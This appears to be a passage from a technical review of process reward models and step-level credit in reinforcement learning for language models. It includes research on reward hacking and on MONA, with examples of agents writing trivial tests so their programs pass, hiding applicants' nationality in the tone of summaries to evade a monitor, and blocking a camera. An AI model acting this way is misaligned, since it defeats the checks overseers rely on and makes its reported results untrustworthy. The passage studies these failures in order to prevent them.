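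The size of the gain is less certain. Jung and colleagues report the spread over three evaluation runs, which may not reflect how much results would vary between training runs. The published lead of 4.3 points over GRPO was measured with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the best of the four models tried. The other three, including the larger GPT-5.4, gave averages of 61.5% to 62.8%, all still above GRPO. ProVer generated 2.4% to 16.8% more text than GRPO, but its updates on SearchQA took 62% longer.

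### Asking a general model about each step

ProVer needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help with tasks where every attempt fails. Fan and colleagues fill this gap with the yes/no model mentioned at the start, Jev 1.13. Their method, DM-PRM, shows it the log of an attempt and asks one question per step: did this step make progress toward completing the task? With $p_k$ for the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

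$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the eight attempts at the task. DM-PRM adds $w\,c_k$ to whatever advantage the training method has computed, with $w = 1$ on ALFWorld and $w = 0.3$ on WebShop.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 150 iterations. Besides GRPO, Fan and colleagues tested GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already provide step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. The table gives success rates in percent:

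| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO (23.7, 29.2 and 13.1 points) are much larger than any in the mathematics experiments above. The ALFWorld gains are also well established, because each GRPO configuration had three training runs on the same games, and the 95% interval for the gain in unseen rooms is 23.4 to 35.1 points. DM-PRM gains only 2.1 to 6.9 points over the methods that already assign credit to steps. Comparing attempts, without a PRM, can therefore provide most of DM-PRM's improvement over GRPO. However, DM-PRM with GRPO learned faster than GiGPO, reaching 80% validation success after 70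 iterations rather than 120.

The standard WebShop software shuffles the shopping goals differently for training and validation, so 91% of the validation goals also occur in training. On goals not used in training, GRPO reached 69.2% and DM-PRM reached 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points based on one run of each method.

The question also contains information that GRPO lacks. For ALFWorld, the question defines going to an unsearched place as progress and returning to a searched one without a reason as no progress. The trained agents go to new places in 37.5% of their steps, compared with 14.0% under GRPO. Fan and colleagues' control is a fixed rule that rewards any valid, effective and non-repeated action, so it doesn't test how much a simple bonus for visiting new places would achieve.

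The model's scores mostly don't repeat the outcome, even though the log ends with whether the attempt succeeded. On ALFWorld, the kind of step explains 39% of the variance in the scores and the outcome explains 7%. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. The whole run was shorter than with GRPO because the agents finished sooner.

### How policies exploit step scores

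Several exploits depend on the number of steps and can work even when the PRM scores every step correctly. When Gao, Xu and colleagues added up positive scores, their policy padded its solutions with one-word steps. In VPPO, Liu and colleagues initially gave partial credit to everything before the first error, and the policy learned to divide its work into many small steps. A single step with five correct lines followed by a mistake gets no credit, but if the policy writes those six lines as separate steps, the five correct ones keep their credit. The PRM's scores are correct in both cases, but the solutions become long and fragmented.

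Liu and colleagues defend against this by withholding credit from the last part of the correct prefix, over a length equal to that of the prompt, so that small steps just before the error earn nothing. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but they acknowledge that they chose the length of the cut because it worked in their tests, and that the method still depends on the policy marking its steps as "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The opposite exploit, merging a whole solution into one step, appeared in experiments with PURE and with the unsupervised PRM. Deducting the baseline per token instead of per step removed the incentive in PURE.

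Policies often stop early when the PRM is the only reward. PURE's policy answered "Thank you", and a PRM trained on human labels led another policy to give empty answers. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM scores alone, and its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to negative weights on early tokens. If ten early tokens each have a weight of −0.2 and a later one has +1, the total is −1, so the update makes the whole sequence less likely and the policy seldom reaches the good token.

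They conclude that even perfect process rewards are unsafe when used alone in this way. This is true when each score is compared with one overall average, but not when the differences between neighbouring scores are used. For example, the success probability of a correct solution to a hard problem might start at 0.2 and rise to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 over three steps. The three step scores average 0.6, so the first two steps get negative weights even though both improved the policy's chances. The differences are +0.1, +0.2 and +0.5, so all three steps get positive weights.

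PRPO's outcome term and fixed constants are meant to prevent the collapse. When Ding and colleagues replaced the constants with a mean and standard deviation computed from each batch, the best accuracy was nearly the same, at 64.0%, but accuracy dropped to almost zero from the sixth epoch on.

In WebShop, comparing every step with one average taught the agent to avoid buying, the decisive action. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so before training the average score was 0.08 for buying and 0.46 for searching, while the average over all steps was 0.20. Training therefore encouraged searching and discouraged buying. In a pilot run, the number of attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases.

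Policies can also produce activity that resembles careful work. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success probabilities as rewards, their policies learned to rephrase the question without solving it. Fan and colleagues tested a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to any action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier result. Their ALFWorld agent then spent more of its steps looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. After 60 iterations it solved 11.4% of the tasks in seen rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO. When the yes/no model scored the actions instead, these idle actions fell from 23% of all steps to 3%.

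The most common defence against reward hacking is to keep the answer check in the reward. This prevents the cruder failures, such as empty answers, because they fail the check. It doesn't catch solutions that exploit the PRM and still reach the right answer, such as the long, repetitive ones that ended a PURE run after 361 updates. Short experiments can miss such failures. ProVer's runs used about 12,800 attempts and DM-PRM's about 19,200, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million. The agent results therefore don't yet answer DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking in large-scale training.

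Some failures can be detected before training starts. Fan and colleagues recommend scoring the first batch of attempts and comparing the average score of each kind of action with the overall average. If the actions that complete the task score below the overall average, as buying did, the agent will learn to avoid them.

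## Whether step labels teach more than outcome labels

Most reinforcement learning results don't show whether step labels are worth their cost, because the methods being compared differ in more than their labels. A cleaner test is to train two copies of the same model on the same solutions, one with step labels and the other with outcome labels.

### Early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* made the first broad comparison on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. In the process-based version, the model imitated solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, it saw five worked examples, sampled its own solutions and trained on those with the right answer. The "trace error" is the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found a wrong step:

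| Training of the policy | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Solutions that an ORM ranked highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two methods have similar final-answer error rates, although the outcome method needs at most four tokens of human input per question and the imitation method needs hundreds. Their trace error rates differ more. One outcome-trained solution reached the right number of face masks for two days by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". But the trace error rates are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

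Most of the table compares outcomes with human solutions, which aren't step labels. Only the PRM used step labels, and it improved on the ORM by less than a point on each measure. It also started from the ORM's parameters and learned from 1,560 solutions with step labels, while the ORM had about 680,000 solutions with outcome labels.

Although the ORM was trained on outcome labels, it also learned something about steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. For early steps, another likely reason is that any error so far is already present in the partial solution, while the outcome is still undecided. But the result was similar for the last step alone. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific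 to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more step labels. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, their large PRM chose a correct answer from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. But the ORM had about ten times as much training data, and the PRM's data consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

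They therefore used the large PRM to label data for much smaller models. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and trained three reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Suppose the pencil problem has a third solution, which makes the false division and then subtracts 2 instead of 3, so that it reaches 16 by luck. If the large PRM makes no mistakes, the labels are:

| Solution | Steps, from the large PRM | Outcome, from the large PRM | Outcome, from the answer check |
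|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends in 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False division, ends in 15 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False division and wrong subtraction, ends in 16 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models trained on step labels were the best at selecting among 500 candidates at every amount of data. Models trained on the large PRM's outcome labels came second, and those trained on labels from the answer check came last.

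The meaning of this result depends on the baseline. The step labels and the large PRM's outcome labels agree on which solutions are flawed, so the difference between them measures the value of knowing where the error is. The answer check also rewards flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so comparing step labels with it measures the value of catching those solutions as well as the value of locating errors. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's outcome labels as the baseline because they think lucky answers are a bigger problem on MATH than elsewhere. That is the right baseline for studying the value of location, but a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels should compare them with the answer check, because it is free and outcome labels that catch lucky answers are not.

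Lightman and colleagues' curves also suggest that a few step labels train a reward model about as well as many outcome labels, which would explain the similar results on GSM8K. Their experiment kept the policy fixed, so it doesn't show how either kind of label affects reinforcement learning.

### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* contains a theorem that seems to point the other way. A policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has written $n$ solutions of $K$ steps. Each step has a true reward $r^*(s, a)$, but the learner sees only the total $R$ for each solution. It picks step rewards from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, which must include the true ones, by fitting the totals:

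$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(s_k^i, a_k^i) - R^i \Big)^2$$

The learner then uses $\hat{r}$ to judge a different policy $\pi$, and the accuracy depends on how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. With $d^\pi$ for the probability that $\pi$ produces a whole solution $\tau$, or that it reaches a state and takes a given action there, the two measures of coverage are

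$$C_{\text{traj}} = \sup_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_k \sup_{s_k, a} \frac{d^\pi(s_k, a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_k, a)}$$

Trajectory coverage $C_{\text{traj}}$ compares whole solutions, and state-action coverage $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares single steps. Lower numbers mean better coverage. Suppose a robot chooses between two tools at each of 20 stations and arrives at the next station either way. The old policy chooses by coin flip, and the new one always takes the first tool. The new policy is twice as likely to take that tool at any station, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But it is $2^{20}$ times as likely to take the first tool at all 20 stations, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about a million.

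The theorem needs only the smaller number. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor, the error in the expected total reward $J(\pi)$ is at most

$$\big| J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi) \big| \lesssim K^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}| / \delta)}{n}}$$

Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $K^3 C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta) / \varepsilon^2$ solutions. Methods that use every step's reward also need data in proportion to $C_{\text{sa}}$, so using only totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This factor can still be large, since going from 10 steps to 64 multiplies $K^3$ by 262.

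Surprisingly, accurate totals are enough. The proof uses a change-of-measure lemma to rule out errors that cancel in the data but not for a new policy, as might happen if a reward model scored the first half of every solution too high and the second half too low. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, and two endings, X and Y, can follow. What follows the state doesn't depend on how the policy reached it, so all four combinations occur in the data. If the total error is zero for AX, AY, BX and BY, then A and B must have the same error, and X and Y must both have its opposite. The errors therefore also cancel for a policy that combines the openings and endings in different proportions. States where the errors vary more must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as they occur there.

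A and B share an error that depends on the state, like the potential in reward shaping. Outcome data can therefore be enough to find a good policy even if it doesn't show which step was wrong.

In text, the state is the whole prefix, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last prefix and the last step together make up the whole solution, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ equals $C_{\text{traj}}$. If the robot's state included every tool it had used, $C_{\text{sa}}$ would also rise to about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that the two measures essentially coincide for language models that append tokens. The older bound, which uses $C_{\text{traj}}$ but lacks the factor $K^{3/2}$, is therefore better in this case.

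Outcome data are still no worse than step rewards up to a polynomial factor, but neither has a useful guarantee when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enormous, so the guarantee is useful only for policies close to the one that generated the data. If a new policy makes no step more than 1.1 times as likely, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2.6 for 10 steps but can reach 446 for 64 steps.

The theorem also defines process supervision more narrowly than the experiments do, as step rewards that add up to the outcome. If the only reward comes at the end, every earlier step gets 0 and the last step gets the outcome, so the step rewards add no information to outcome supervision. Human step labels do add information, so the theorem doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues' result.

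### When totals hide the answer

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. When good coverage is possible, outcome feedback needs at most about $K$ times as many samples as a standard method with step rewards. But the learner has to jointly fit the reward model and choose where to explore. If it fits the reward model first, it can get stuck with a policy that gathers no useful data, however many samples it collects.

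They also construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Each reward alone can help the learner find the best choice, but the sum gives almost no information until the learner is already close to it. The tasks are artificial, but they show that outcome feedback can be insufficient even when there are few steps and the transitions are known.

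Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how evidence about a step fades before it reaches the outcome. Let $\Delta^2$ measure the statistical difference that a good or bad step $t$ makes to the solution's state right after it, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of such a difference that can survive one further step. At the end, at most $\eta^{K-t}\Delta^2$ is left. To tell the two cases apart from outcomes, with the two error probabilities adding up to at most $\epsilon$, one then needs

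$$n \ge \frac{(1 - \epsilon)^2}{\eta^{K-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, roughly $\ln(n\Delta^2) / \ln(1/\eta)$ steps. With a million outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 for $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the data adds only 6.6 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and about 2 for $\eta = 0.7$.

Suppose each step is sound with probability 0.9 and a single error ruins the solution. With 50 steps left, a sound prefix succeeds 0.5% of the time and a flawed one never does, so it takes about 200 outcomes to see one success from the sound prefix. At a probability of 0.7, it takes about 56 million. Coverage worsens at the same rate, because a policy that makes no mistakes always ends in a state that the data rarely contain. Emadi says this is why the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie doesn't apply.

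Outcome labels also give weaker evidence of an error when later steps repair it. Such an error barely changes the probability of success, so missing it matters little if only the final answer counts. But an irreversible error has a small effect on the outcome only while the policy usually fails anyway, so avoiding it becomes valuable once the policy gets better at the later steps.

Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only outcomes, but a learner that also sees the steps can work backwards from the final state. For example, a two-state process might keep its state at each step with probability 0.9 and succeed if it ends in state A. After 50 steps, starting in A rather than in the other state raises the chance of success by only 0.000014. But a learner can tell from a few hundred observed transitions that states tend to persist, and so infer that A is the better place to start. Critics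 in reinforcement learning can use this inference. For text, it requires recognising that two differently worded prefixes represent the same state.

Emadi also argues that parallel rollouts help little, because their outcomes are correlated. At the correlation of 0.49 found for GSM8K, even a large number of rollouts is worth only about two independent ones. This limit doesn't apply to rollouts sampled separately from one fixed prefix, which are independent.

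The fading was tested on synthetic processes with a chosen $\eta$, so the critical horizon for real reasoning is unknown. If that horizon were 32 steps, a 200-step solution would need at least six evenly spaced checks, far fewer than one per step.

### Learning from the first error

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can do with first-error labels. The learner reads one solution at a time, guesses the position of the first error and then learns the true position from an expert. They assume that one of $M$ candidate verifiers agrees with the expert on every step. The learner can guess by taking a vote among the candidates, then discard those that turn out to be wrong. Each mistaken guess eliminates at least half of the candidates, so with a million candidates the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes, however long the solutions are.

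False positives, or "soundness mistakes", are much harder to rule out. With $M$ candidates, a learner that must never accept a wrong step can make up to $M - 1$ mistakes in the worst case. If it is allowed to accept one wrong step, the worst case falls to the order of $\sqrt{M}$, or about 1,000 mistakes for a million candidates.

A good verifier can greatly improve a weak policy. If the policy writes a correct next step half the time and a solution has 20 steps, it completes a correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the policy gets up to ten tries per step, the policy succeeds 98% of the time and writes about 40 steps on average. Outcome labels would be nearly useless for training this policy without the verifier, because almost all of them would be 0.

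This calculation requires every accepted prefix to have a good chance of a correct next step. The expert must therefore reject steps that are true but lead nowhere, which correctness labels alone don't guarantee. The verifier also needs training on the prefixes that its own decisions lead to. If it wrongly rejects a step, the policy may try something that never came up when the expert was making the decisions. Balcan and colleagues prove that training only on the expert's interactions can raise the rate of accepted errors by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of verifiers. Their theorems don't compare step labels with outcome labels.

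### Step checks learned from outcomes

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge steps without giving it any step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a language model read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step and predict whether the solution is right. The reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the step labels, even though they don't affect the reward.

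The training used 3,200 mathematics solutions for the ProcessBench results. AgentProcessBench measures how often a model finds the first error in an agent's log:

| Model | ProcessBench $F_1$ before | After | AgentProcessBench accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |

The score of 85.2 is higher than that of any trained PRM in the comparison but below o1-mini's 87.9. An implicit PRM built on the Instruct model scored 26.7 with the same 3,200 solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. The gain depends on the written reasoning. When the Instruct model gave its labels without it, training raised the $F_1$ score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

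Fan, Cong and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning and $S$ what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid S) \;\ge\; H(D \mid S) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, S)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the step labels. It must be large if the outcome is hard to guess at first, the final prediction is usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. If the three corresponding terms are 1, 0.47 (an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning contains at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

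However, the right-hand side can never exceed one bit, because the outcome has only two possible values. Reasoning that shows only that an error exists somewhere would satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how the model learns to locate errors, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

The method does not always teach a model to find errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its $F_1$ score on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell, apparently because it had learned to recognise failed solutions without checking them properly. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both tasks. Gains were smaller on agent tasks, which fits the condition that steps should determine the outcome, since an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking any clearly wrong step. Better error detection also did little to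 improve answer selection. With the Thinking model as judge, best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie want a policy with a high total reward, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts in full. Trace errors and ProcessBench measure whether the steps are right, which can't always be determined from outcome labels.

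The number of steps and the policy's success rate matter too. Suppose again that each step is sound with probability 0.9 and that errors are never repaired. One can then calculate how much information each kind of label contains on average:

| Steps | Solutions without an error | Outcome label | Position of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.98 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05 bits | 4.7 bits |

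A step-labelled example contains about twice as much information as an outcome label for the short solutions and 100 times as much for the long ones. This is consistent with the near tie on GSM8K and the clearer advantage of step labels on MATH, although those experiments also differed in the amount of step data.

TIPS appears to break this pattern, but its Qwen models could already find many errors before the training, so its 3,200 outcome labels only had to reinforce the reasoning that led to correct predictions. Those labels contain at most 3,200 bits, far too little to teach a model from scratch how to check mathematics. The theorems about sample size assume a learner that starts with only a set of candidates, so they can greatly overstate how many labels a pretrained model needs.

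## Rewarding steps as a safety measure

A developer might prefer to reward steps even when a model would learn just as much from outcome labels. A model rewarded for results learns whatever methods produce good results, including ones nobody would have approved. This is mostly harmless in school mathematics, but an agent rewarded for a company's profits could learn to mislead customers, and the developer couldn't tell from the profit figure.

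*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, argues that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding results. People can't specify everything they want from a result, so they reward a proxy. A capable enough system may find it easier to raise that proxy by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task. Supervisors can instead judge whether each step is sensible. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. An AI that advises a business would be rewarded for decisions that a supervisor finds sound in advance, whether or not they later make money.

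*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* applies the argument to an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If the reward is their total satisfaction over time, the assistant may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the steering. Unlike a penalty, this works even if nobody detects the steering.

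Uesato and colleagues found fewer reasoning errors with process-based training, but they tested it only on school mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. They didn't test tasks where a bad step can improve the measured outcome, such as manipulating users, which may well raise their reported satisfaction.

### Whether the safer method also performs better

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also argue that safer methods often reduce performance, and that this loss, known as an alignment tax, discourages developers from using them. Their process reward model chose correct solutions more often than their outcome reward model did, so they conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax and hope that this will encourage its use.

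The evidence for this claim is narrow because the experiment kept the policy fixed, so it didn't measure how well or how safely a policy behaves after training on step rewards.

Outcome-only training has since weakened the claim where it matters most for adoption, because DeepSeek-R1 showed that a developer can build a capable reasoning model without paying for step labels. The case for step labels therefore has to rest more on safety. Lightman and colleagues' comparison of reward models still holds, and several later methods improved on GRPO by adding step scores. But most of those methods kept the outcome reward, so their gains don't show that a policy trained only on approved steps would perform as well.

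*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes outcome rewards as highly effective but liable to reward right answers reached through invalid reasoning. One of its remedies is to reward a right answer only if every step passes verification. This avoids rewarding lucky answers, but it requires a reliable check for every step.

Ought had expected developers to move gradually towards rewarding outcomes. Training a whole system on its final results nearly always improves its score on the chosen measure, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones built from separately designed parts.

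### Cutting the link to later rewards

Rewarding steps doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the weight on a step includes the rewards of later steps, so an early step gets more weight if it makes later rewards possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which leaves later rewards out of a step's weight.

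The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind.

Training proceeds as follows. The agent takes a step, and an overseer rates how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. This rating is the approval, $r^A_k$. The environment may also give an immediate reward, $r^I_k$. The training code then treats the step as a complete episode, so no later reward reaches it:

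$$G_k^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{j \ge k} \big( r^I_j + r^A_j \big), \qquad G_k^{\text{MONA}} = r^I_k + r^A_k$$

Training optimizes each step without counting later rewards (myopic optimization), but the overseer thinks ahead when approving steps (non-myopic approval). The agent can still learn long plans as long as each step looks promising to the overseer.

One of the test environments shows the difference. An agent first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which is rewarded for passing those tests. The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the program's score. With invented scores, the returns for the first step are:

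| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests | Share the program passes | Ordinary return | MONA return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. Under MONA, the overseer's slight preference for thorough tests is enough to favour them, even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are a way to cheat.

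Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. A MONA agent choosing a step has an incentive to influence that step's immediate result and reward, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by deceiving the overseer about the current step. It might also find a multi-step hack by accident, or have learned one before this training began.

### Where the approval comes from

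In MONA, the overseer's rating of a step must not depend on the step's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out several automatic labelling methods, including Math-Shepherd's rollouts.

A PRM trained on success probability violates this rule even if each step is weighted only by its own score. Its labels record how often rollouts succeed, so the score already contains information about later results. If "success" means passing the agent's own tests, writing trivial tests raises the success probability, and the PRM will reward it. A human correctness label doesn't have this problem, but it loses its advantage if training adds later rewards to it. Both conditions therefore have to hold:

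| Source of the step score | Step weighted by its own score | Step weighted by its full return |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement made without seeing results | MONA | Process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning; later rewards flow back |
| Rollouts | Later results enter through the score | Later results enter both ways |

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best policy if the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, and they present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But "best" is defined by the measured reward, and if that reward is flawed, the best policy may be one that cheats. MONA's protection therefore depends on an overseer who approves of sensible steps rather than one who perfectly predicts the measured reward.

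### Three environments built to tempt the agent

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the programming environment, ordinary training led the agent to write correct but trivial tests, often all with the same expected output, and to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

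In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicts the right decision every time and the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher and rarely triggered the monitor, because the agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not.

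The monitor's penalty may not have caused the hiding. In another run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the result was almost the same. Earlier safety training may have already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

Another experiment in the loan environment directly tested approval from rollouts. A frozen model finished the task from each summary, and the result of its decision served as the approval. The hacking returned, as the agent again encoded nationality in the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to it. A rollout-trained PRM gets its labels in a similar way, so this is good evidence that myopic training isn't enough with such a PRM.

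In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both. A fully myopic agent behaved as intended, but agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. The approval came from a policy that the researchers had computed to behave as intended, so the experiment shows what good approval can achieve but not how to obtain it.

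### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies that the overseer doesn't appreciate, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

How much performance MONA loses compared with ordinary training depends on how many good strategies the overseer would miss. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues don't measure this loss, because the strategies MONA gave up in them were cheats. A theorem shows that MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert if the overseer's approval matches the value function of the expert's policy. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers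 could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

### What the overseer can foresee

MONA moves the burden of planning to the overseer, who may judge badly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) raised an objection originally from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer approves a step by imagining where it leads, so a step can earn approval if it makes a bad future look good. If an AI is writing a book, the overseer might approve the first paragraph because the book seems likely to sell, without realising that it will become propaganda for AI.

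Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to make its current step look good, but they argue that deception within a single step is easier to detect and that a developer can shorten the steps until the overseer can judge them. This answer is reasonable when the agent needs many unusual actions to prepare a hack. It is less convincing for a step like the first paragraph, which is short but has effects that are hard to foresee.

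Filan also questioned the programming result. If the first step were rewarded only for correct tests, trivial tests would earn the full reward, and nothing in MONA would discourage them. Lindner agreed that the rating model probably also preferred comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this realistic, since a person would also find trivial tests odd, and he expects an honest plan to earn at least slightly more approval than preparation for a hack. The team didn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore shows that a weak preference by the rater can be enough, but the method still needs the rater to have some preference.

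Giving the overseer better predictions doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to rate the loan summaries. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on that prediction would approve the hack without understanding it.

### When a model gives the approval

People can't rate every step of a large training run, so a developer would probably train a model to supply the approval. *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level supervision to GRPO, warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM. Myopic training removes only some of these exploits. Padding a solution no longer raises the returns of earlier steps. But a PRM that gives an empty answer a high score has misjudged a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent that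 kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval on a small scale. The approval was the difference between two classifiers' predictions, one for the probability of intended behaviour and one for the probability of hacking:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
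|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

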